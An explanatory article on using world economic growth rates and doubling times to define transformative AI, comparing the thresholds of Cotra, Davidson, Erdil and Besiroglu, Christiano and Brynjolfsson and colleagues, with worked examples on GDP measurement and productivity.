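# Economic-growth thresholds as definitions of transformative AI

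## Growth rates, doubling times and how output is counted

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. This comparison conveys scale but doesn't specify what to measure, so some researchers use a rate of economic growth instead. Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) on when human-level AI might arrive. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, by her colleague Davidson (2021), notes that she used the term for AI that drives gross world product, the world's total economic output, to grow at about 20–30% a year. A growth threshold of this kind is a growth rate or doubling time that, once reached, counts as the arrival of transformative AI.

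The definition is hard to apply as it stands. A few small national economies could grow at 25% while the world total barely moved. The definition doesn't specify which prices to use when adding up cars, haircuts and computing time, although AI may make some of these very cheap and leave others expensive. It also doesn't specify how long the growth must last. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects Kuwait's output to shrink by 16.7% in 2026 because of the war in the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). If Kuwait recovered all of that within a year, its output would grow by 20% for reasons unrelated to AI.

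### From a growth rate to a doubling time

Growth compounds. Output that grows at a rate g each year is (1 + g)^T times its starting size after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is a fraction, so 3% is 0.03.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
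|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1,024 |

After ten years, output is more than twice as large with 30% annual growth as with 20%. A doubling time of T years corresponds to a yearly growth rate of g = 2^(1/T) − 1, so output that doubles in five years grows by 14.9% a year. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate approximates the doubling time well at 3%, but underestimates it at the higher rates that growth thresholds use. At 30% it gives 2.3 years instead of 2.6, and at 100% it gives 0.7 years instead of 1.

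Davidson calls growth of 30% a year "explosive growth" and describes it as ten times today's pace. He gives the example of electrification in Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. The "ten times" is approximate, because although 30% is ten times 3%, the doubling time is only about nine times shorter, and ten years of 3% growth in a single year would be 34%. These differences are small, but anyone who writes "ten times the current rate" into a definition has to specify which of these they mean and what the current rate is.

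### What output includes

World output, or gross world product, is the value of all final goods and services that the world produces in a year. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the same measure for one country. Davidson also calculates world output by multiplying the number of people by their average income, so 8 billion people with an average income of $15,000 would give a world output of $120 trillion. The two methods agree, roughly speaking, because whatever one person spends on goods and services becomes someone else's income.

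GDP counts only final output, to avoid counting the same thing twice. Final output is consumed, invested, bought by government or exported, while intermediate output is used up in making something else. If a mill sells flour to a bakery for $1 and the bakery sells the loaf to a household for $3, GDP rises by $3, not $4, because the price of the loaf already includes the flour.

This rule matters for AI because AI companies sell much of their output to other companies. A household's chatbot subscription is final output, but a law firm's subscription to the same chatbot is an intermediate input, which reaches GDP only through the legal services the firm sells. A new data centre is investment, which counts as final output, so it adds to GDP while it is being built, before anyone uses it.

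National accounts also subtract imports. When an American company buys $10 million of servers from abroad, US investment and imports both rise by $10 million, so US GDP doesn't change. The servers count toward the GDP of the countries that made them, and they count once in world output wherever they were made. US companies are now importing servers on a large scale. The IMF expects AI investment to support US growth but, as The Straits Times reported, it also expects the large import content of that investment to offset the boost.

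A good deal of useful work never enters the sum at all. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the example of cooking: the work of preparing a meal is part of measured GDP when a restaurant does it, and no part of it when someone does it at home. (Philip Trammell is a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI.)

Output per person is output divided by population. If output grows by 3% and population by 1%, output per person grows by about 2%. Whether a growth figure refers to total output or output per person matters a lot at today's rates, but would matter very little if output grew by 30% a year.

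### Taking out price changes

Nominal GDP values output at current prices. If every price rises by 5% and people buy exactly what they bought last year, nominal GDP grows by 5% even though output hasn't changed. Real GDP removes the price changes, so it reflects the quantity and quality of output. An economy can grow by making better phones as well as by making more of them.

The deflator is the price index used to remove price changes from spending. If spending rises by 8% and the deflator by 5%, real output has grown by 1.08 / 1.05 − 1, or 2.9%. A growth threshold has to refer to real output because any country can reach 30% nominal growth through inflation. Even in an ordinary year, rising prices can account for more than half of the growth in spending. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported that the IMF forecasts global inflation of 4.7%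 for 2026, well above its forecast for real growth.

Behind the single number for real growth there are thousands of goods whose quantities grow at different speeds, and the statistician needs some way to average them. The usual method is chain weighting, in which each good counts in proportion to its current share of spending. Trammell writes it, for consumer goods, as

real growth = (share of good 1 × quantity growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × quantity growth of good 2) + …

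Each good's growth is weighted by its share of spending, so a good that takes 20% of spending and grows by 1% adds 0.2 percentage points to total growth. Applying the same rule to investment and government purchases as well gives the growth of real GDP. Statisticians calculate growth for each pair of years with fresh weights, then link the years in a "chain" by multiplying the growth factors. Growth of 2% followed by growth of 3% gives 1.02 × 1.03, or about 5.1% over the two years.

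Under this formula, a sector with 10% of spending would have to quadruple its output in a single year to add 30 percentage points to growth. Reaching a high growth threshold therefore requires either rapid growth in most of what people spend money on, or a fast-growing sector that is large and stays large. But spending shares change, and when cheap goods lose their share, chain-weighted growth can remain low while the production of many things speeds up.

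"Current" prices also change during the year over which growth is measured. Trammell points out that with yearly data the statistician must use the first year's prices, the second year's, or some mixture. Suppose a country spends $50 on food and $50 on computing. The next year it buys the same food and twice as much computing, and the price of computing has halved. Spending is still $100, so nominal GDP has not changed. At the first year's prices, the second year's purchases are worth $150, so real growth is 50%. At the second year's prices, the first year's purchases are worth $75 and the second year's $100, so real growth is 33%. The Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of the two, gives 41%.

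The choice hardly matters when changes are ordinary. If computing grew by 6% in the example and its price fell to match, the two answers would be 3.0% and 2.9%. But near a growth threshold, changes would probably be large and uneven, and two honest statisticians with the same data could disagree about whether growth was above 40%, or above 30%.

### Output and productivity

Output can rise because people work more hours, because they have more machines, or because they get more out of the same hours and machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and its growth is the part of output growth that more inputs do not explain. If a bakery makes 5% more loaves with the same staff and ovens, its TFP has risen by 5%.

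For a whole economy, Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, starts from a standard production function:

output = TFP × K^α × H^(1−α)

K is physical capital, H is labour adjusted for skill, and α, a number between zero and one, is the weight given to capital. If α is one third, capital grows by 3% and labour grows by 1.5%, then the combined inputs grow by 2% (one third of 3 plus two thirds of 1.5). If output grows by 3% over the same period, the remaining 1% is TFP growth.

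Any threshold that uses TFP has to specify how TFP is calculated, because economists use different methods. Jones prefers to credit productivity with the part of capital growth that happens only because higher productivity made investment worthwhile. With his method, the 1% in the example becomes 1.5%. By the same method, TFP accounts for 2.0 points of the 2.5% yearly growth in output per hour in American private business between 1948 and 2013, a more skilled workforce for 0.3 and capital for 0.1.

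A threshold based on total factor productivity (TFP) would also differ from one based on output. Trammell describes an economy in which robots make everything, including more robots. If each robot produces one robot's worth of goods a year, and the economy puts 30% of its output into new robots, then the number of robots and total output both grow by 30% a year, ignoring wear and tear. TFP does not grow at all, because the robots never get better at their work and all of the growth comes from adding more of them. The case is stylised, but it is a reason to be careful about the common habit of treating fast productivity growth and fast output growth as the same thing.

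### How fast output grows now

The latest official figures, from the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), put world real GDP growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, as The Straits Times and The Korea Times reported. At 3.1% the world economy doubles in 22.7 years, and at 3.5% in 20.1. The July forecast for 2026 was 3.0%, and The Straits Times attributes the increase of 0.1 percentage points largely to continued investment in AI infrastructure. AI therefore already shows up in world growth figures, but this revision mainly reflects the building of data centres and the hardware that goes into them.

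These headline figures weight countries by the purchasing power of their output, which gives poorer countries a larger share of the world total than market exchange rates would. The IMF publishes a separate overview using market exchange rates, and the two world growth rates can differ.

Davidson says the world economy has grown by an average of about 3% a year since 1900. He says the rate rose between 1900 and 1960, mostly because poorer countries were catching up with richer ones, while output per person in the richest countries grew at a fairly constant pace throughout.

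The best-known record of that constancy comes from the United States, which Jones uses to represent the "frontier", the richest group of countries at any given time. He finds that US real output per person grew by about 2% a year for nearly 150 years, with an average of 2.03% from 1870 to 2007. Growth over shorter periods stayed fairly close to that average, at 2.50% a year between 1950 and 1973, 1.82% between 1973 and 1995, and 2.55% in the boom of 1995 to 2001. Even the Great Depression, which cut output per person by nearly 20% in four years, did not permanently change the trend, and by 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak.

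Jones states these figures in "chained 2009 dollars", which means that the series is chain-weighted and 2009 only sets the unit. In those dollars, output per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, an almost 17-fold increase. That is about four doublings, or one every 35 years. At 30% annual growth, the same increase would take less than eleven years.

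## Why define transformative AI by economic growth

The growth threshold began as an attempt to quantify a looser definition of transformative AI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and it wanted a term for the kind of AI that would matter most. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose these revolutions because he thinks both permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

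Karnofsky saw that this left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which he still called "far from precise". AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Finally, it would qualify if an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons drove the transition directly.

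In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) wrote that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, partly because people usually use "fourth industrial revolution" to mean something much smaller. He charted six measures of human wellbeing and empowerment across recorded history and found that they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

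### Cotra's derivation

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) kept the comparison with the Industrial Revolution and expressed it as a growth rate. A user called nostramus quotes her reasoning in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold rise. The world economy now grows by about 2–3% a year, so another tenfold rise would bring growth to 20–30%. Cotra adds that the world economy would more than double within four years of someone developing such AI.

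In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she expressed the same idea in doubling times, with the economy doubling every 2.5 years instead of every 25. This version is slightly stricter, because an economy that doubles every 2.5 years grows 32% a year.

The derivation depends heavily on the figure for early growth, which nobody knows well. If output grew by 0.05% a year before 1700, the rise was twentyfold and the threshold should be 40–60%. If it grew by 0.2%, the rise was fivefold and the threshold should be 10–15%. The economist Benjamin Jones raised this problem in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's work. (He is not the Jones who wrote *The Facts of Economic Growth*.) He was disputing whether a past tenfold rise makes another one plausible, but his objection also applies to a threshold based on such a rise.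 He prefers to measure the increase in percentage points. Growth went from near zero to about 3%, an increase of about 3 points whichever early figure one uses. Adding 3 points to today's rate would give a threshold of only about 6%.

Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive and said he would rely on it less. But he asked Jones to imagine economists in 1600, when growth had already risen from 0.03% to 0.3%. An economist who looked only at percentage-point increases would have dismissed growth of 3% as unprecedented, and would have been wrong. Davidson also suggested using only early growth rates that lasted for several consecutive doublings of world output. This would stop anyone from picking an arbitrarily low rate, since even one doubling takes almost 700 years at 0.1% a year.

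Tenfold is therefore a reasonable convention, but the historical data don't require it. The exact number probably made little difference to Cotra's own forecast, which estimates when developers could afford enough computation to train a transformative model. *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of her method, says that the forecast depends mostly on her comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and that she would probably have used the same ones with a somewhat different definition. The number matters much more for deciding whether the threshold has been crossed.

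### Potential growth and observed growth

Under Cotra's definition, the software must be capable of causing a tenfold acceleration in economic growth if it were "used everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". Her definition is therefore about the growth that AI could produce, which may differ from the growth that actually happens. Davidson's paraphrase, AI that "drives" such growth, omits the condition about use and, read literally, requires the growth to occur.

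The two readings can give opposite answers, as these invented cases show.

| Case | Growth AI could produce if firms used it wherever profitable | Growth in published figures | Cotra's definition | Observed growth of at least 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI at once | 25% | 25% | Met | Met |
| Law and habit slow adoption | 25% | 5% | Met | Not met |
| Recovery from a disaster, with little help from AI | 4% | 25% | Not met | Met, unless AI must be the cause |

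Published statistics cannot settle whether AI has met Cotra's definition. If growth is 5%, AI may be too weak to raise it further, or people may not be using AI everywhere it would be profitable. To find out which, an analyst would have to use a model to estimate how fast output would grow if every firm that could profit from AI adopted it. Growth of 25% would be better evidence, but the analyst would still have to show that AI caused it.

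The word "profitable" is also ambiguous. Suppose a hospital could save money by using AI to diagnose patients, but the law requires a doctor to do it. One analyst could call this use of AI profitable but illegal, while another could call it unprofitable because the hospital would lose its licence. If many large industries were in this position, the two analysts could disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

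The proviso suits Cotra's purpose, which was to forecast when the technology would exist. She told Filan that a transformative model is one that would double the economy within a couple of years if someone dropped it into today's world. How quickly courts, hospitals and factories would adopt it is a separate question. By contrast, Davidson's full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), estimates the chance that world output will actually grow by more than 30% a year by 2100, a forecast anyone could check against published figures.

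### The case for growth

A growth threshold doesn't depend on how the AI works. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that older terms, such as "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence", imply that people should worry mostly about systems that are human-like or very general. Karnofsky thought this focus too narrow. A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously while lacking many human abilities. Cotra told Filan that the definition was also meant to avoid arguments about whether AI would be one program or many, and whether it could have feelings or love. Growth suits this aim because it measures total output. A 25% rise in world output counts the same whether it came from one model or thousands of specialised ones, and from new research or robots on building sites.

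A growth threshold is neutral only among the ways AI could transform the world through the economy. A government might use AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, which could change history without raising economic output. Karnofsky's definition could include that case, but a growth threshold would miss it.

Filan pointed out that being neutral also makes the definition vague about what to look for, and Cotra agreed. She said she and her colleagues use more specific pictures when they plan, and for her forecast she imagined a single trained model that people copy and use everywhere. Karnofsky was also more specific in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, where he focused on AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. This description is easier to picture, but it would exclude AI that took over most office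 and factory work and left research to people.

Another advantage is that governments and international bodies already measure output. A new index of AI's importance would need years of data before anyone knew which values were normal, whereas Davidson can use estimates of world output that go back to 10,000 BCE. In those estimates, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

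The early numbers are rough and don't agree well with Cotra's 0.1% before 1700, but there is good reason to believe that growth was once far slower than it is now. Benjamin Jones draws on an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett. If American output per person had already been growing by 2% a year for two centuries before 1870, it would have been about $57 in 1670, in 2009 dollars, which is too little to live on. So growth must have been much slower for most of history, though nobody can say exactly how slow.

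Growth also reflects AI's effects outside tests, whereas a model can pass a difficult exam without changing how anyone works. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, expressed surprise at how capable AI models had become without yet affecting much that matters. Benjamin Jones makes a similar point about computing. The number of calculations a given amount of money can buy has grown by more than 30% a year, yet American productivity growth seems, if anything, to have slowed.

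### Objections to growth

Economic growth lags behind its causes. Muehlhauser suggests that the Industrial Revolution's effect may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, although most of it came later. Cotra's figure of 1% growth applies to the years after 1850, so a person who waited for growth to reach that rate might have been 40 years too late to influence the outcome. The delay could matter even more for political power. Daniel Kokotajlo notes in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that European states ruled most of the Americas by 1700, when world output still seemed to follow its old trend.

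Cotra's proviso deals with part of this delay, because AI meets her definition as soon as it could produce the growth. However, no one can tell from published figures when that happens. Forecasters can also use growth only to state the size of the change they mean, and rely on earlier signs when deciding what to do. Someone who expects 25% growth in 2040 can still work out what AI would have to be able to do by 2035.

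Growth figures also don't show what caused the growth. Cotra's definition requires the software to cause the acceleration, so applying it means comparing actual growth with the growth that would have happened without AI. If the world economy grew by 25% and would otherwise have grown by 3%, AI added 22 percentage points. But suppose the boom needed both AI and a new source of cheap energy, and growth would have stayed at 3% if either had been missing. The same comparison then attributes 22 points to AI and the same 22 points to cheap energy. If AI systems had also invented the energy source, the national accounts would record the new power plants but not who designed them.

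Karnofsky's detailed definition leaves attribution to judgement. The technology that AI develops must become "widely credited" as the most significant driver of the transition. This avoids dividing the growth into exact shares, but experts could take years to agree, and might never do so. Attribution is easier at very high thresholds. An oil discovery or a recovery from war can explain a boom in one country, but it is hard to think of anything other than a major new technology that could keep the world economy growing by 25% a year for several years. At a threshold of 5% or 6%, many more explanations would be possible.

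Another concern is that people often use growth as a proxy for other outcomes. Trammell says some people who ask him about AI and growth really want to know whether AI could upset the balance of power between countries, lock in a utopian future or threaten human survival. He thinks this makes some sense, because growth under ideal conditions is much easier to model than AI's effect on the value of the future. But he now thinks growth is much less tightly linked to these outcomes than he used to believe and argue. One reason is that measured growth can stay slow even when AI transforms production.

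Trammell still thinks that sufficiently advanced AI would probably push world growth above the fastest sustained catch-up growth of the last century, but he doubts that slow growth would imply safety. A growth forecast is useful for anyone interested in output, but those concerned with military power or catastrophe should forecast these directly, or at least explain why growth would accompany them.

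### Other indicators

Trammell wants better indicators because AI may make events move faster than legislatures can, and governments may then need to agree on their responses in advance and let an economic measure trigger them. His example is a basic income that starts to expand only once more than 80% of national income goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software, rather than to workers. People who disagree about whether AI will replace workers might still agree on such a rule.

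Defining transformative AI by capital's share of income, though, would miss a boom in which workers also gained. If an economy pays $60 of every $100 in wages, and AI doubles both output and wages, capital's share stays at 40%. That share could also double to 80% without any growth, if wages fell from $60 to $20 while total income stayed at $100.

Transformative AI could also be defined by energy use. In a reply to Trammell, Jess Riedel argues that GDP tracks how fast people are getting what they want, and that anyone who cares about dramatic physical changes should measure those directly, for example through energy use or the number of planets colonised. Energy is measured in physical units, so no one has to decide which year's prices to use. But an AI system that discovered cures for several major diseases might use very little energy, and more efficient chips could do more work with the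 same electricity. Energy use would also rise if companies built enormous data centres that turned out to be useless.

Karnofsky's wage criterion is closer to a direct measure of what AI can do. It refers to the tasks people did for pay in 2016, so it doesn't change when workers switch to new jobs. But an assessor would have to test AI on a very large range of work, and the criterion would exclude a system that transformed one field of science while leaving most jobs unchanged. Karnofsky therefore listed it as only one of several ways to qualify. Real interest rates, the cost of borrowing after inflation, might respond before output does, but they reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

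In February 2025, Trammell wrote that he had started looking for a replacement for GDP but was still mostly reading and thinking.

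## Choosing the growth rate or doubling time

Cotra's threshold is growth of 20–30% a year. Other researchers set it at 30%, at a doubling of world output within four years, or at several times the usual growth in total factor productivity (TFP). These thresholds are far apart, though someone who sees them in different forecasts could easily take them for versions of the same one. An economy in which output per worker grew by 4.5% a year could meet the TFP definition, while the 30% definition requires growth more than six times as fast.

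### Growth of 30% a year

Davidson defines explosive growth as "> 30% annual growth of gross world product (GWP)". He contrasts it with a "standard story", in which growth slows or rises to perhaps 4% a year by 2100. Growth of 12% a year, which would double world output about every six years, would be extraordinary but fit neither description.

His wording, like Cotra's, sets no minimum duration, so a single year of recovery from a disaster would meet it. For example, if a disaster cut world output from 100 to 75 and output returned to 100 the next year, growth in that year would be 33%.

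Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, exclude this case by requiring a year with real world output "exceeding 130% of its maximum value over all previous years". In the example, the earlier maximum is 100, so output has to pass 130 before the growth counts. When output has never fallen, their rule and Davidson's give the same answer.

The 130% rule can also delay recognition of a real boom. Suppose output falls from 100 to 70 and then, thanks to AI, grows by almost 36% a year, to 95, 129 and 175. Growth passes 30% in the first of those years, but output doesn't exceed 130% of its earlier maximum until the third. This delay is a minor drawback compared with the benefit of excluding recoveries, and it matters only if a disaster comes just before the boom. However, the rule doesn't require growth to last. If output rose from 100 to 131 in one year, it would meet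 the rule even if it fell back to 100 the next.

Erdil and Besiroglu also specify that output means what statistical agencies would measure under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, with new products included and data collected often enough. A boom that agencies measured badly could therefore still qualify, but someone would have to estimate what they would have recorded under those conditions.

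Forecasting sites have adopted the rule, sometimes under a looser title. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a question on whether the world economy will grow by more than 30% in a single year before 2043. The title would cover a year of recovery from a downturn, but the question's text requires output above 130% of the highest earlier figure. Metaculus has a similar question requiring output 25% above that of every previous year, listed beside one by the forecaster Barnett on growth above 30%.

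Davidson's main reason for choosing 30% is that it is ten times the current growth rate. Some economic models give a figure of similar size. In these models, machines do all the work and the economy can grow about as fast as it can add computing power. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the historical growth of computing power at 20–30% a year and predicts that output growth will rise towards that rate. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an older model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate of improvement in computing, which Hanson took to be 40%. These models make a threshold in the tens of per cent plausible, but they don't favour 30% over 20% or 40%.

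In such models the growth rate also depends on things other than AI. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an economy that invests part of its output in AI workers and part in other capital. They estimate that an AI worker costs about $15,000, based on the price of hardware and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Growth exceeds 30% if the economy saves at least 20% of its output, which is in line with what Western countries have saved in the past. If wear and tear is small enough to ignore, growth in this model is proportional to the saving rate, so an economy with the same AI that saved only 10% would grow by 15% and miss the threshold.

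### Christiano's doubling test

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 blog post "Takeoff Speeds" proposed a test that people often cite alongside these thresholds, although he designed it for a different purpose. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Christiano wanted a criterion that people could check against economic data.

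Kokotajlo, in an article for the research group AI Impacts, quotes Christiano's definition of slow takeoff as "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" that comes "before the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles". Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. In general, an economy that doubles in n years should already have doubled in 4n years or less.

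The test therefore concerns the order of two events and doesn't identify when transformative AI has arrived. If the world economy kept growing by 3% a year, neither event would ever happen. Even the "slow" outcome would be fast in the everyday sense. The longer doubling requires average growth of 18.9% a year for four years, and both doublings could be complete within five years, a pace Bostrom would have called moderate.

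A four-year interval can overlap with a one-year interval, so the test depends on what "before" means. Suppose world output grows by 3% a year for a long time and then doubles in a single year, growing at a steady rate within that year. About seven weeks before that year ends, output is already twice what it was four years earlier, so a four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling is. If that were enough, this abrupt takeoff would count as slow. To avoid this, the four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling starts, which is how Kokotajlo reads the test.

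Even with that reading, the result can depend on small details. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on an online forum, divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. It argues that AI could improve gradually for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect GDP, and then quickly overtake the rest. A reply, apparently by Christiano, uses the simplest version of this economy, in which AI is a perfect substitute for people. Total output is then human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year.

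Suppose first that human output stays constant at 1. If AI output is a, total output is 1 + a now and 1 + 3a a year later. Output doubles over that year if

1 + 3a = 2 × (1 + a)

which gives a = 1. The first one-year doubling therefore starts at the moment when AI output equals human output. Counting years from that moment, the economy looks like this.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
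|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2.4% |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7.1% |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

AI output tripled four times between year −4 and year 0, so in year −4 it was 1/81. Total output was therefore 1.012 in year −4, and it grew by a factor of 1.98 by year 0. This is just short of the doubling that the test requires, so the takeoff counts as fast. Growth was slower before year −4, so no earlier four-year interval meets the test either.

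If AI output grows slightly more slowly, at 2.9-fold each year, the one-year doubling starts a little later, when AI output is 1.11 times human output. By then total output has grown 2.08-fold over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is at about 2.97-fold annual growth in AI output. At fourfold growth the takeoff clearly doesn't count as slow, since total output grows only 1.5-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling. If AI output doubles each year, total output never doubles within a year, because human output isn't growing.

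The reply reaches the opposite result for the threefold case because it assumes that human output was also growing. With human growth of 3% a year, total output grows 2.19 times in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff is slow. The boundary also rises to about 3.2. Growth unrelated to AI can therefore determine which label applies.

Real economies would differ from this one in several ways. According to the reply, AI and people would probably make each other more productive, at least at first, so total output would exceed the simple sum and rise earlier, while a shortage of chips and other capital would probably slow AI's growth. Both effects would make a slow takeoff more likely. A fast takeoff would be more likely if AI systems worked mainly on AI research, as they might, because few people work in that field. AI systems could then speed up AI progress once they did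 the work of millions of people, long before they matched the output of billions. Some of the disagreement might also be about accounting, since takeoff could be slow or fast, according to the reply, depending on how one values AI research relative to other work.

Christiano's test is thus a poor way to classify cases close to the boundary, and this example suggests that plausible cases could lie there. Its two halves are easier to use separately. For instance, Metaculus has a question on whether world output will double within four years at some point before 2050. This uses the four-year doubling as an ordinary growth threshold, regardless of what happens afterwards.

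### Productivity growth of three to five times the average

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), instead define transformative AI by its effect on total factor productivity (TFP). According to a summary by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger, they mean AI that increases TFP growth "by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages". They expect this could happen because AI leads to radically new goods and ways of producing them, makes mental work abundant compared with other inputs, or gives rise to new kinds of organisation.

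To compare this with the other thresholds, one has to convert TFP growth into output growth. Higher TFP also leads to more investment, which raises output again. If the quality of the workforce doesn't change and capital eventually grows as fast as output, Jones's production function gives

growth in output per worker = TFP growth / (1 − α)

where α is capital's share of income. With the usual share of one third, output per worker grows 1.5 times as fast as TFP.

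If TFP growth has historically averaged 1% a year, the definition requires TFP growth of 3–5%. Output per worker would then grow 4.5–7.5% a year, doubling every 10 to 16 years. At the lower end, 3 points of that growth come directly from TFP and 1.5 from extra capital. Growth in this range would be two to four times the historical rate for American output per person, but far below 30%.

The wording "at least 3 to 5 times" gives two minimums, so it is unclear whether four times the average would be enough. Increasing growth "by" three times could also mean adding three times the average to the existing rate, which would turn 1% into 4%. The requirement also depends on which average is used. With Jones's figure of 2.0% a year for American TFP growth, which already includes the extra capital, it would be 6–10%.

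A deeper problem with the conversion is that it treats capital's share of income as fixed. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, finds that automating all production would greatly reduce workers' share of income. As capital's share rises, the same TFP growth supports more output growth. With a capital share of 60%, TFP growth of 3% corresponds to growth of 7.5% in output per worker, and with a share of 90% it corresponds to about 30%. If machines make everything, output can grow quickly with no TFP growth, as in Trammell's robot economy. So the TFP definition is much easier to meet than the 30% definition in an economy like today's, but a highly automated economy could grow by 30% a year without meeting the TFP definition.

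The same economists use other definitions for other purposes. For a conference in September 2025, they asked contributors to assume that a very powerful technology existed and to work out what would follow. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe that technology as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. That definition doesn't specify how fast the economy would grow, which makes it useful for studying growth.

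### The thresholds on one scale

The table lists the thresholds by growth rate. The TFP figures assume a historical average of 1% and a capital share of one third.

| Threshold | What must grow | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, TFP growth at 3–5 times the average | Output per worker | 4.5–7.5% | 15.7–9.6 |
| Christiano, the longer doubling | World output | 18.9% on average | 4 |
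| Cotra | World output, if firms used AI wherever profitable | 20–30% | 3.8–2.6 |
| Metaculus, 25% above every previous year | World output compared with its earlier peak | 25% | 3.1 |
| Davidson | World output | More than 30% | Less than 2.6 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output compared with its earlier peak | More than 30% | Less than 2.6 |
| Christiano, the shorter doubling | World output | 100% | 1 |

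A threshold higher in the table isn't always easier to meet. If world output grew by 19% a year for four years, it would double without meeting the 30% threshold. If it grew by 31% in one year and by 3% in each of the three years around it, it would meet the 30% threshold but grow by only 43% over the four years. The doubling times for one-year thresholds also apply only if growth continues at the same rate, which the thresholds don't require.

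### High and low thresholds

The main advantage of a high threshold is that growth above it is easier to attribute to AI. Attribution is harder at lower rates, as US data show. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the American think tank Economic Innovation Group, discusses a recent rise in US productivity growth that occurred while companies were investing heavily in AI. But the rise began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Its start also coincided with a wave of new businesses and job changes as the country came out of the pandemic.

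EIG considers what would happen if productivity growth rose from 1.5% to 2.2% a year and stayed there. After ten years, GDP per person would be 7% higher than otherwise, a substantial gain but "hardly unprecedented", given the productivity boom of 1995 to 2004. A threshold of half a percentage point of extra growth would count such a rise as the arrival of transformative AI, even if AI contributed little to it. Waiting helps somewhat, because EIG thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts, but it also removes some of the advantage of a low threshold, which is an early answer.

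The time between growth reaching a low threshold and reaching a high one depends on how sharply growth accelerates. Suppose world economic growth is 3% in year 0 and the growth rate doubles every five years.

| Threshold | First year in which growth reaches it | Output at the start of that year (year 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 12 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 14 | 3.1 |
| 30% | 17 | 6.0 |

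On this path, growth reaches 30% twelve years after it reaches 6%, and by then the world economy is already six times its original size. In the economy where AI output triples each year, the choice of threshold hardly affects the date. Growth there rises from 7% to 20%, 50% and 100% in successive years, so thresholds of 20% and 30% are met only a year apart. People who use different thresholds can therefore agree on a date if they expect a sudden acceleration, but not if they expect a gradual one.

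A high threshold can also miss a large change. If growth rose to 15% and stayed there for twenty years, world output would increase 16-fold, about as much as American output per person increased between 1870 and 2014. Few historians would hesitate to compare that with the Industrial Revolution, even though growth would have stayed far below 30%. Growth of 30% therefore works better as a sufficient condition than as a definition, because reaching it would be strong evidence of a transformation, but a transformation could happen without it.

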